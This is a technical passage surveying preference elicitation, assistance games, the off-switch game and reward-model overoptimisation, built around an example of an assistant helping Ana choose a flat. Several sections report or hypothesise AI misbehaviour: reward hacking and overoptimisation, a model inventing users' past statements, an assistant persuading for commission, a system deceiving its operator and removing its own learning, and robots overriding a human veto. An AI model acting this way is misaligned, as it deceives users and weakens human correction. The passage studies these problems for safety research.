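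Suppose Ana's assistant starts with a shortlist of A and C. If she picks A, she must be commute-first, so A stays. If she picks C, she must be space-first, so B replaces C. The new question, "A or B?", is better. On the two larger problems, this procedure took 0.15 and 0.05 seconds. Depending on where it starts, it can settle on a shortlist that is not the best.

Information gain makes more sense than one-step value of information when the system will use what it learns for many later decisions. It also avoids the problem in Boutilier's circle, where a system using one-step value of information would stop asking. A question about one outcome there gains about 0.92 bits, so a system that maximises information gain would keep asking.

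Reward models have to judge many pairs of answers, including pairs that nobody has compared. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study which pairs to show people if the goal is to predict the preferred answer in every pair. For each pair, their program estimates the difference in score, *m*, with a margin of error, *w*. Their simpler algorithm chooses the pair with the largest *w* − |*m*|, while some standard methods choose the pair with the largest *w*. Suppose *m* is 3 and *w* is 2 for one pair, and *m* is 0.2 and *w* is 1 for another. The standard methods would choose the first pair, even though its preferred answer is already clear. The simpler algorithm would choose the second, because the margin of error is wide enough that either answer could be the preferred one.

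Their example has *d* unrelated pairs. The true difference in score is 1 for all but one pair, and a small number ε for the last. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the method based only on the margin of error needs about *d*/ε² labels, because it keeps collecting labels for pairs that are already settled. The new method needs about *d* + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the old method needs about 10,000 labels and the new one about 200.

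A more elaborate algorithm comes with a guarantee. The main term in the number of labels it needs is proportional to

ρ\* = the smallest achievable value of max [ (variance of a pair's estimated difference) / (its true difference)² ]

The algorithm chooses how often to ask about each pair, aiming to make the maximum over pairs small. Zhao and Jun prove that any method that reliably gets every pair right needs a number of labels proportional to at least 8κρ\*, where κ = *p*(1 − *p*) and *p* is the probability of the preferred answer in the most lopsided pair. If *p* is 0.9, 8κ is 0.72, so ρ\* is at most about 1.4 times the corresponding quantity in the lower bound. The full guarantee has further terms, constants and logarithms. The algorithm also has to be given a rough estimate of how lopsided the preferences are in advance. At the end, people have to answer all its main questions again,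 because the guarantee does not cover answers to questions chosen in response to earlier answers.

They tested the simpler algorithm against five other ways of choosing pairs, using Anthropic's stored human comparisons of chatbot answers. They kept a small language model fixed and trained only a final layer of weights, adding 50 labels at a time. Over 50 runs, the algorithm consistently predicted the stored choices more accurately than the baselines. A method that only reduced overall uncertainty did well early but improved slowly, while one that always selected the closest pairs started slowly and caught up. In another test, the trained models chose the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 requests. The results favoured the algorithm, but some differences were within the margin of error, and the answers were scored by two other reward models, not people.

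Trying to get every pair right also leads the assistant to ask about near ties. If Ana finds two flats almost equally good, choosing the wrong one does little harm, and she may not be able to say reliably which she prefers. This matters less for a reward model trained on many people's labels, since errors can average out, but it makes the method a poor way to choose questions for one person.

### Constructing a comparison

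A system can also construct the options it asks about. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people answer unreliably when two options are almost identical and also when they are so different that there is little basis for comparing them. They use the ideal-point model. If *D*(*x*) is the squared distance from a person's ideal to option *x*, the probability that she picks *x* over *y* is

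P(*x* over *y*) = σ( (*D*(*y*) − *D*(*x*)) / (*s* · √(*D*(*x*)² + *D*(*y*)²)) )

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model and *s* sets the amount of noise. Because the noise grows with distance, her choice between two options far from her ideal is close to a coin toss, unless one is much further away than the other.

This formula leads to a recipe for the most informative pair. The midpoint between the two options should be the assistant's current best guess of the person's ideal, so that both answers are equally likely. The options should differ along the direction the assistant is most uncertain about, and a numerical search sets how far apart they are. If the assistant's best guess for Ana is 70 square metres and a 30-minute commute, and it is mainly unsure about size, it might ask her to compare flats of 60 and 80 square metres, both 30 minutes from work.

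The flats in the ideal pair may not exist. When the system has to use real options, it picks the available pairs most like the ideal one and calculates the information gain only for them.

Nadagouda and colleagues tested the method in three settings. With simulated users in four dimensions, it located the ideal point about as well as an earlier synthesis method when there was little noise, and better when there was more. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the earlier method was designed for a different choice model. On one person's stored choices between summaries of Reddit posts, checking only 60% or 20% of the candidate pairs gave accuracy comparable to checking them all, and took much less time. On a simulated mobile robot, the method tuned the controller to follow a path more closely than random questions did, and at least as closely as a search over a fixed set of candidates.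 None of these experiments tests the method's assumption that people are least reliable when options are very alike or very different.

### Language models that ask questions

All these methods need a list of features or options before they can ask a question, but a language model can start with an open one. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 question people for five minutes about which articles they would read, when stealing bread is acceptable, or what counts as a valid email address. Among 388 participants, GPT-4's questioning led to better predictions than instructions people wrote themselves in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded speed. Not all of the differences were statistically significant.

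GPT-4 had no explicit measure of its remaining uncertainty about a person's preferences. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) added one in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*. Their system, OPEN, uses a language model to list ten features of news articles. A Bayesian program then picks the comparison with the highest information gain, and the language model puts it into words. In a test with about 40 real people per condition, these comparisons led to better predictions than those the language model chose itself. Given the same answers, the Bayesian program also made better predictions than the language model.

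Two systems from 2026 develop this division of labour. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) study how an assistant should answer someone it knows nothing about. For example, a physiotherapist asking about back pain may want clinical detail, while a patient may want simple advice. They cite a finding that when leading language models asked questions first, their answers fit the user's preferences worse than a generic answer did in 29% of cases.

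The CAPE system first learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. It then asks a new user five questions about how she wants the answer written, such as how much she wants a conversational tone, on a scale from 1 to 5. After each reply, it updates its estimates of all her preferences and chooses the next question based on either its uncertainty about each preference or information gain. For example, it may ask about formal definitions next if she strongly dislikes a conversational tone, or about humour if she likes one. A separate language model, GPT-4.1, then writes an answer to suit the predicted profile.

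The researchers evaluated CAPE on medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems, with 100 problems of each kind and 50 simulated users per problem. CAPE considered 15 possible preferences for each problem, of which users typically cared about only two to four. It learned from 80% of the problems and was tested on the rest. GPT-4.1 also judged how well the answers fitted the users' preferences. The table scales the scores so that a generic answer gets 0 and an answer written with the user's full profile gets 100.

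| Method | Medical | Maths | Social | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask good questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| CollabLLM, a model trained for general interaction | 20.3 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 20.0 |
| Population average, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

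CAPE did best in every domain with about 12,000 parameters, while the language models it was compared with had 8 billion. Most of its score came from general patterns in what users want. Asking five questions added only about five points over predicting from the population average without asking any. Five adaptive questions closed 24% of the gap between the population average and a perfect profile, and five random ones closed 21%, so choosing questions adaptively saved about one question. Without the learned connections between preferences, asking questions barely helped.

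The model trained by reinforcement learning received a reward only at the end of each conversation, based on the final answer. This gave it little evidence about which questions had helped, and it often settled on a fixed list. On one medical problem, it asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions, none of which concerned anything they cared about. When two users gave different answers, CAPE changed its next question in 39–62% of cases, compared with 0–28% for the trained model. Adapting is not enough by itself, because CollabLLM changed its questions more often than CAPE on maths problems but asked about general topics and scored poorly.

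Simulated users can also make a system look better than it is. In one version of the test, the simulated users elaborated on their answers, and the reinforcement-learning model learned to invent earlier statements by the user, which the simulated user then accepted. The main test avoided this by having users give only minimal answers, but those users did not change their minds or contradict themselves as real people do.

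*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps investors pick a portfolio and chooses between several kinds of question. It can ask investors to compare two portfolios, say which of two goals matters more, or confirm a rule such as a limit on risk, and it can also learn from free text. Before the conversation starts, the system builds a prior from a survey of investors, and developers can check and edit the rules it has learned. It keeps 200 candidate sets of weights on the investor's goals and estimates how much the answer to each possible question would reduce its uncertainty about the ranking of the portfolios, with adjustments to stop one type of question from dominating. A language model then words the chosen question. The system stops when its uncertainty about the ranking has stayed low for several rounds and further checks support the recommendation.

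The test used 75 portfolios and five simulated investors, including a cautious retiree and an aggressive young investor. Each investor had a hidden utility function, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 answered for them. The researchers ran 50 simulations of 15 turns for each investor. They compared GUIDE with OPEN, PEBOL (another Bayesian system), GPT and Claude models that asked their own questions, and simpler versions of GUIDE. After the investor's opening message and one question, GUIDE's average utility loss was 0.278, compared with 0.678 for OPEN and 0.651 for PEBOL. After five turns it was 0.038, more than 90% below both. GUIDE also reached its lowest loss at least as quickly as the GPT and Claude models.

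The variety of questions contributed little to GUIDE's head start. A version that kept the same prior and method of discovering the investor's goals, but otherwise asked only for comparisons, began with a loss of 0.279, while versions without those two features started above 0.44. The test may also favour GUIDE because the simulated investors' hidden utility functions were weighted sums of portfolio features, much like GUIDE's own model. Real investors may not fit that form. Li and colleagues had already found that their simulated people matched human participants well on articles and email addresses, but not on moral questions.

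Asking more questions sometimes made GUIDE worse. For the retiree and the aggressive young investor, its loss fell quickly and then fluctuated after the fifth turn, while the version limited to comparisons improved more steadily and ended with a lower loss. Tiwari and colleagues think a type of question GUIDE had not used recently could look informative late in the conversation but disturb a model that already fitted well. They recommend the full system when there is time for only a few questions and a simpler set of question types for longer interviews. GUIDE's stopping rule is meant to end the conversation before this happens, but the experiment ran every conversation for all 15 turns, so its results do not show how much loss would remain when the rule ended the conversation.

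## Acting, asking or offering options under uncertainty

An assistant usually has to act before it knows everything about a person's preferences, however well it picks its questions. Ana's assistant can choose the flat with the highest average utility, choose the one that limits her worst possible loss, give her a short list, or propose a flat and wait for her approval. The best approach depends on how far the assistant can trust its own probabilities and Ana's judgement.

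### Average utility or worst-case loss

Unlike averaging, the minimax regret rule doesn't need a prior. For each option, the system finds the largest utility loss the person could suffer under any utility function it has not ruled out, then picks the option with the smallest such loss. Ana would lose 0.8 with Flat A if she is space-first, and 0.8 with Flat B if she is commute-first. She would lose 0.3 with Flat C in either case, so the system picks C.

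At 50/50, averaging also picks C. The two rules differ after Ana chooses A over B, which raises the probability that she is commute-first to 0.9. Averaging then switches to A. Minimax regret stays with C because she could still be space-first, even though A has a 90% chance of being her favourite flat. If the designer treats her answer as proof, the space-first hypothesis is ruled out and minimax regret picks A. In its basic form, minimax regret therefore requires an answer that might be mistaken to either count for nothing or be treated as certain.

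The rule makes most sense when nobody has good grounds for a prior, or when the person wants a guarantee. It still needs a common utility scale, because it compares losses under different utility functions.

An assistant that offers a short list doesn't have to choose between the two rules. If Ana sees both A and B and picks without error, she gets her favourite whichever type she is. If she picks the wrong flat 10% of the time, her expected utility is 0.92, the same as when the assistant asks "A or B?" and follows her answer.

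### Shrinking the worst case with questions

Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, use questions to reduce the worst-case loss. Their program stores only a lower and an upper limit for the utility of each outcome. The worst-case loss of a decision *d* is

MR(*d*) = max [ EU(*d*′, *u*) − EU(*d*, *u*) ]

where the maximum is over every alternative decision *d*′ and every utility function *u* within the limits. To compare *d* with one alternative, the program assumes the least favourable utilities for *d*. It puts outcomes that are more likely under *d*′ at their upper limits and outcomes that are more likely under *d* at their lower limits.

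Each question is one step of a standard gamble, as in the interview for prenatal testing. Each answer moves the lower or upper limit of one outcome's utility to *l*, the gamble's probability of the best outcome. The program keeps asking until the worst-case loss is acceptable.

Suppose the assistant knows that C's utility is 0.7, but knows only that A's and B's lie between 0.2 and 1.0. It recommends C, with a worst-case loss of 0.3, and considers a question about A. If Ana prefers the gamble, the worst-case loss stays at 0.3, because B might still be worth 1.0. If she prefers A and *l* is above 0.7, the worst-case loss can fall to 1 − *l*. Wang and Boutilier compare three rules for choosing a question, which would work out as follows here:

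| The rule maximises | Result for Ana |
|---|---|
| Improvement after the less helpful answer | This is zero for every question, so the assistant stops at once |
| Plain average of the improvements after each answer | It sets *l* at 1.0, where Ana cannot prefer A, and repeats the useless question |
| Average weighted by the probability of each answer | It sets *l* at 0.85, and if Ana prefers A, the worst-case loss falls to 0.15 |

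The same problems appeared in their simulations of a bidder in three auctions, with 27 possible sets of bids. The first rule stalled after at most five questions, with an average actual loss of 0.3. The plain average left a worst-case loss of 0.18 after 40 questions. The weighted average brought the worst-case loss below 0.1 within 20 questions and the actual loss below 0.1 after five.

The weighted average needs a prior over utilities, but only to choose questions, so a bad prior leads to extra questions without weakening the guarantee. Wrong answers from users would weaken it, but the simulated users made no mistakes.

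### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the person knows the goal. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the reward at each step as

*R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ)

where *s* is the state of the world, *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are the person's and the assistant's actions, and θ is the goal. The assistant has to infer θ from what the person does.

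In the game, the assistant learns what the person wants while they both act, rather than in a separate interview. It can start on work that would help with any likely goal, such as collecting the payslips Ana will need for any flat. The person can also choose her actions partly to show the assistant what she wants, and the assistant must decide whether to interpret them that way.

In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two Tetris shapes. At one point, the shape she wants needs only a block at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot gives the shape she wants a probability of 0.3, and she puts a block at the side. If the robot assumes that she builds as though she were alone, this move has probability 1 if she wants the first shape and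 1/2 if she wants the other. Its probability for the shape she wants therefore rises only to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.46, so it adds a block on top and completes the wrong shape. Starting with a block on top would not have helped her either. Under this assumption, she cannot correct the robot in time whenever it begins more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape.

Their solution is a robot that assumes she chooses her moves with its reaction in mind. If she wanted the other shape, she could have made that clear by putting a block on top, so when she puts one at the side, the robot can infer which shape she wants, whatever it believed before. They prove that this reasoning leads to optimal teamwork in a class of similar games. But someone who wants the other shape and puts a block at the side without considering how the robot will interpret it could end up with the wrong shape.

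Even when a person and an assistant share a goal, good strategies for working together are hard to compute. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of strategies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with guarantees for games that repeat many times. In the long run, the players earn at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. The guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm, which real people are unlikely to do.

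### When to let the person decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models deference as a single decision in which a robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person switch the robot off if she objects. Suppose the action has utility +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4, and switching off has utility 0.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected utility |
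|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 | −0.20 |
| Do nothing | | 0 |
| Defer to someone who never errs | 0.6 × 1 | 0.60 |
| Defer to someone who errs 20% of the time | 0.6 × 0.8 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 2 | 0.32 |

If the person errs with probability *e*, deferring is worth 0.6 − 1.4*e*, so it is worse than doing nothing when *e* is above about 43%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot always does at least as well by deferring to a person who never errs as it would by choosing an alternative, and does strictly better if it thinks its action could turn out either good or bad. Deferring helps for the same reason as asking a question, because the robot learns something about what she wants from her veto.

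People make mistakes, though perhaps fewer when more is at stake. The paper models this by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the choice between allowing the action and switching the robot off, with 1/β in place of *b*. A larger β therefore means more errors. With β = 1, she would wrongly block the good action 27% of the time but wrongly allow the bad one only 12% of the time. Deferring would then be worth 0.34.

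The more confident the robot is that an action is good, the fewer mistakes it should tolerate from the person it defers to. If the probability that the action is good rises to 0.95, acting at once is worth 0.85, while deferring to someone who errs 20% of the time is worth 0.74. Deferring is now better only if the person's error rate is below about 9.5%. Sometimes the robot is right to overrule the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

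But the robot could be overconfident. If the true probability is 0.6 and the robot believes it is 0.95, it acts and loses 0.2 on average, whereas deferring would have gained 0.32. Relying on the robot's own uncertainty to make it defer therefore protects people least when the robot is confidently wrong, which is when they most need a veto.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, connect this decision to preference learning. In their example, a robot uses someone's choices between recipes to learn how much butter she likes in risotto, then decides whether to make a new recipe, keep the old one or let her decide. They confirm that when she can make mistakes, the robot will leave the off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility.

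A system can also learn how reliable a person is. In simulations in *More Than Irrational* (2025), an assistant knew the location of a goal and inferred how quickly each user forgot things. It learned to intervene rarely when a user's memory was good.

### Tests of assistants that infer the goal

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, but Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see. Both earn a point for each correct block placed or removed and lose a point for each mistake.

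A standard reinforcement-learning method built almost nothing, probably because it had to learn to predict the house and act on its predictions at the same time, from very noisy rewards. AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. A neural network predicts the house and the person's next actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan. With a simulated person, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and reduced the number of actions the person took from 245 to 179. An assistant that imitated a human helper built about 3%.

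Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human helper. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed others like them. But participants had a complete plan of the house in front of them, while Ana has no such plan of the flat she wants.

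An assistance game also needs a model of how people behave. Simulated people trained only to earn points built much faster than real players and predicted those players' actions poorly. A model that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions from five people worked better.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same framework to language models. Its system, REVOIR, has a language model list several things the user might mean and estimate how likely each is. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and asks one only if the expected benefit, minus the burden on the user, exceeds that of acting now.

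In a test with simulated users, each assistant had to prepare meals while respecting hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of these preferences when it had examples of other users' preferences. A model trained to ask useful questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. An assistant that always asked did about six percentage points worse than REVOIR.

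REVOIR also considers whether the user could correct a mistake afterwards. For example, Ana's assistant can draft an email to a letting agent without asking first, but it should ask before signing a lease. On a question-answering task, allowing corrections reduced the total number of questions and corrections REVOIR needed, while the other methods needed more. Reasoning models without this calculation did not adjust in this way. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini asked very few questions above low reasoning effort, and seemed to use the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to check what the user meant.

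REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it could miss questions that are useful only in sequence.

### When to ask for advice and when to offer options

Drexler suggests a simpler rule for when to ask, which is to consult someone when an approval model predicts concern but cannot confidently predict approval. The system can go ahead if the model predicts no concern, and drop the plan if the model confidently predicts disapproval.

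This rule approximates the calculation for deferring. Concern suggests a lot is at stake, and uncertain approval means the person's answer could change the decision. If the action in the off-switch example were worth only +0.01 or −0.02, even a perfect veto would be worth 0.006, less than the 0.02 Ana loses by being asked. Drexler adds that many copies of a system can learn from one person's advice, which saves everyone's time. The rule fails when the model does not predict a concern that people would have, because the system then has no reason to ask.

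For important decisions, Drexler wants systems to offer options before they act. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, without knowing exactly how the person weighs cost against risk. It can offer plans that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other plan is at least as good in every respect and better in one. Ana's three flats all qualify, since the flats with better commutes have less space. But when options differ in many respects, most of them may qualify, and the system still needs a preference model to shorten the list.

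Drexler accepts that missile defence and high-speed trading leave no time to consult people before acting. In strategy, people can approve rapid responses in advance, as American nuclear planners have done.

A list of options can still steer the person who reads it. Suppose one plan would be worth 10 but has a 50% chance of acceptance, while another would be worth 8 and has a 90% chance. An adviser that maximises expected results recommends the second, because its expected value is 7.2 rather than 5, and it can improve its score by exaggerating the benefits to make acceptance more likely. Drexler proposes that the adviser instead maximise the result assuming the client accepts. It would then recommend the first plan and gain nothing from persuasion. He warns that competition may still favour systems whose advice is appealing but harmful.

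### Predicting a preference and acting on it

All these rules assume that the system uses its predictions for the person's benefit. Soares points out that understanding what someone intended does not make a system act on it. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they do not conclude that contraception is wrong. Similarly, a system could predict human preferences perfectly and still pursue something else.

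Suppose Ana's assistant predicts utilities of 0.92 for A, 0.70 for C and 0.28 for B, but its developer programmed it to maximise commission. The assistant will recommend B because B pays the most. A more accurate model of Ana would not change the recommendation, and might help the assistant find the sales pitch most likely to persuade her.

The answer is to build the predictions into the decision rule, so that the assistant chooses the flat with the highest predicted utility for Ana, regardless of commission. A designer can solve this problem and the problem of accuracy independently. Soares sketches a design in which one part of the system's model of the world represents its operator. Fixed rules derive the operator's preferences from that part, and the system rates outcomes by those preferences.

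The details of such a rule affect whether the system helps the person. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding their assistant only for its own correct blocks, and warned that this could encourage it to stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself. Soares describes a system whose operator has a friend who needs to go into hiding. If the system rates outcomes only by what the operator sees, it can abandon the friend, report that he is safe, and spend the money it saves on improving the operator's life. To avoid this, it has to rate what actually happens to the friend.

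The rule must also allow the system to be corrected. Soares notes that a system might remove its own learning mechanism if it predicts that further training would lower its ratings of the outcomes it currently favours. A system that treats those ratings as uncertain estimates of what the person wants has a reason to keep learning, just as the robot has a reason to keep its off switch.

But once the ratings depend on the operator's preferences, the system can also score well by making her preferences easier to satisfy. Designers cannot simply forbid it to influence her, because every question it asks influences her to some extent.

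## Errors that appear when a system optimises against the model

Suppose Ana's assistant ignores commission and always recommends the flat with the highest predicted utility. Its predictions still contain errors. A flat can score highly because it suits Ana or because its photographs make it look better than it is, and a search through 40,000 flats for the highest score will find both kinds. Overoptimisation means pursuing high scores so hard that the chosen outcomes are worse than the model predicts, or worse than before. It can happen even when the model is accurate on average.

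### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose the flats' true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model's errors follow another curve of the same shape, independent of the values. A flat's score is its value plus the error. The errors average zero and the scores have a correlation of 0.71 with the values, so the model is useful. But the flat with the highest score probably owes some of that score to luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that in a case like this, on average,

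value = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Both variances here are 1, so a flat is worth half its score.

| Flats searched | Best score | True value of that flat | True value if a few errors are very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

With bell-curve errors, a longer search still finds Ana a better flat, although the gap between score and value grows from 1.1 to 2.3. The last column adds a rare mistake. In one advert out of 1,000, the landlord has entered the weekly rent as the monthly rent, which raises the flat's score by 10. A search of ten flats seldom includes such an advert, but a search of 1,000 includes at least one 63% of the time. The assistant then almost always picks a flat with this mistake, although such flats are on average no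 better than the others. Searching 1,000 flats therefore gives Ana a worse result than searching 100.

The rare mistakes give the errors a heavier tail than the values, so extreme errors are more common than extreme values. If the tail is heavy enough, the top of the list eventually contains almost nothing but errors, and further searching stops helping. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) similarly prove that when errors have heavy tails, a language model can earn arbitrarily high scores while being no more useful than it was before training. The reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, but they warn that future ones might not.

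Errors that are independent of value can waste a search. Errors that favour bad options can make it harmful, as in an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). A chatbot has three possible answers to a request:

| Answer | How often it appears | True acceptability | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
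| Bad, with a feature the model overrates | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Across the chatbot's ordinary output, score and acceptability correlate at 0.88. If the chatbot writes five answers and keeps the one with the highest score, average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.84. If it writes 100, it keeps the bad answer 87% of the time, and average acceptability falls to 0.47, well below the 0.74 it averages without selection.

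*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true value can respond to harder optimisation. It can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or keep falling. Under the paper's assumptions, true value changes direction at most once, so a developer who can measure it can find the best point to stop optimising.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring true value takes many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot against each small model in two ways and checked the results with the large one. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, while reinforcement learning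 adjusts the chatbot so that it writes high-scoring answers more often.

The small model's score kept climbing, but the large model's score rose and then fell. To describe the curves, the researchers measured how far the chatbot's answers had moved from its original ones, using a quantity called KL divergence. With *d* as the square root of that divergence, the gain in true score was

best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

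reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α describes the early gains and β how strongly the curve bends downward. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and falls back to zero gain at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per request, then confirmed it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing.

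Independent bell-curve errors could not have produced the fall, since they only make the gains smaller than predicted. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. Correcting for one such feature may not be enough to prevent the fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same rise and fall in methods that train a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, and correcting for length did not fix it.

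Recent studies find the same pattern when the reward comes from written criteria rather than a model trained on people's comparisons. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained language models on medical questions, using a list of grading criteria as the reward, and tested them on a separate benchmark. The benchmark score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the benchmark score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

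*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the development of 15 versions of Meta's social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A reward model scored version 12's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. But in a week-long test with real users, a measure of how much people used the chatbot fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also jumped. There had been a warning sign in a separate check on conversations from inside the company, where version 12 won only 43.7% of comparisons. The team afterwards treated a reward-model win rate above 65% as a sign of overoptimisation.

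More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 answers to choose from. They start from a simple picture in which the values of answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers and give no information about any others. The gain therefore cannot exceed that from picking the best of the compared answers, and they prove that

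gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

where *K* is the allowed KL divergence and *p* is the share of answers that are relevant to a given request. With *p* = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second limit by less than 40%.

In the experiments, the highest true score grew roughly in line with √log *M*, which explained 97–99% of the variation when the labels contained no noise. But plain log *M* fitted almost equally well for the smallest reward model, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The amount of optimisation should therefore depend on the amount of data. A developer who allows much more divergence than log(*pM*) risks optimising for the reward model's errors.

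A system that searches far more effectively than today's chatbots might do more serious damage. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an agent that knows its environment well and pursues a fixed objective defined over outcomes. They give conditions under which nearly every such objective leads to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about their preferences. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because causing a catastrophe takes skill. In their example, a coding agent that manages an electricity grid would do little harm by making random edits, since even getting a change accepted takes competence. Limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount gives good results, much like stopping at the top of Gao's curve. How far the result applies to real systems depends on whether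 the conditions hold. It also assumes that the objective never changes, whereas developers can keep correcting it.

### Retraining on new behaviour

The usual correction is a cycle:

1. The current system produces new behaviour.
2. People compare samples of it.
3. Developers retrain the reward model on the new comparisons.
4. They optimise the system against the updated model, then start again.

Optimising against the preference model helps to expose its errors. If the model wrongly gives apologies high scores, the system's next batch of answers will contain many of them. People will reject some of the worst, and the retrained model will score such answers lower.

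In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this cycle to train programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared video clips one or two seconds long during training. To test whether the timing mattered, the researchers also trained reward models only on comparisons collected at the start. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so the same volley could go on indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips. Human error cannot explain this result, because the researchers used simulated answers based on the game's true score.

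Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning curve to predict the benefit of retraining. If *k* rounds each cover an equal share of the distance *d*, and α and β stay the same, the total gain is

*k* · (*d*/*k*)(α − β log(*d*/*k*)) = *d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*)

Retraining over *k* rounds adds β*d* log *k*. Going from one round to four adds 1.39β*d*, and going from four to eight adds half as much. The α term doesn't change, so the formula predicts that retraining won't reduce the ordinary disappointment of picking the highest of many noisy scores.

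*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the cycle over four rounds, again with a larger reward model in place of people. After one round, optimising the chatbot too strongly drove its true score below zero. After four rounds, the score stayed positive even under strong optimisation, and the gap between predicted and true scores had narrowed. For most methods the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every version.

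The details of the cycle made a large difference. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the chatbot from its original state each round was safest, although it threw away useful progress along with the mistakes. Chatbots carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with a better reward model. The chatbots had only 410 million parameters, so larger systems may level off at a different point.

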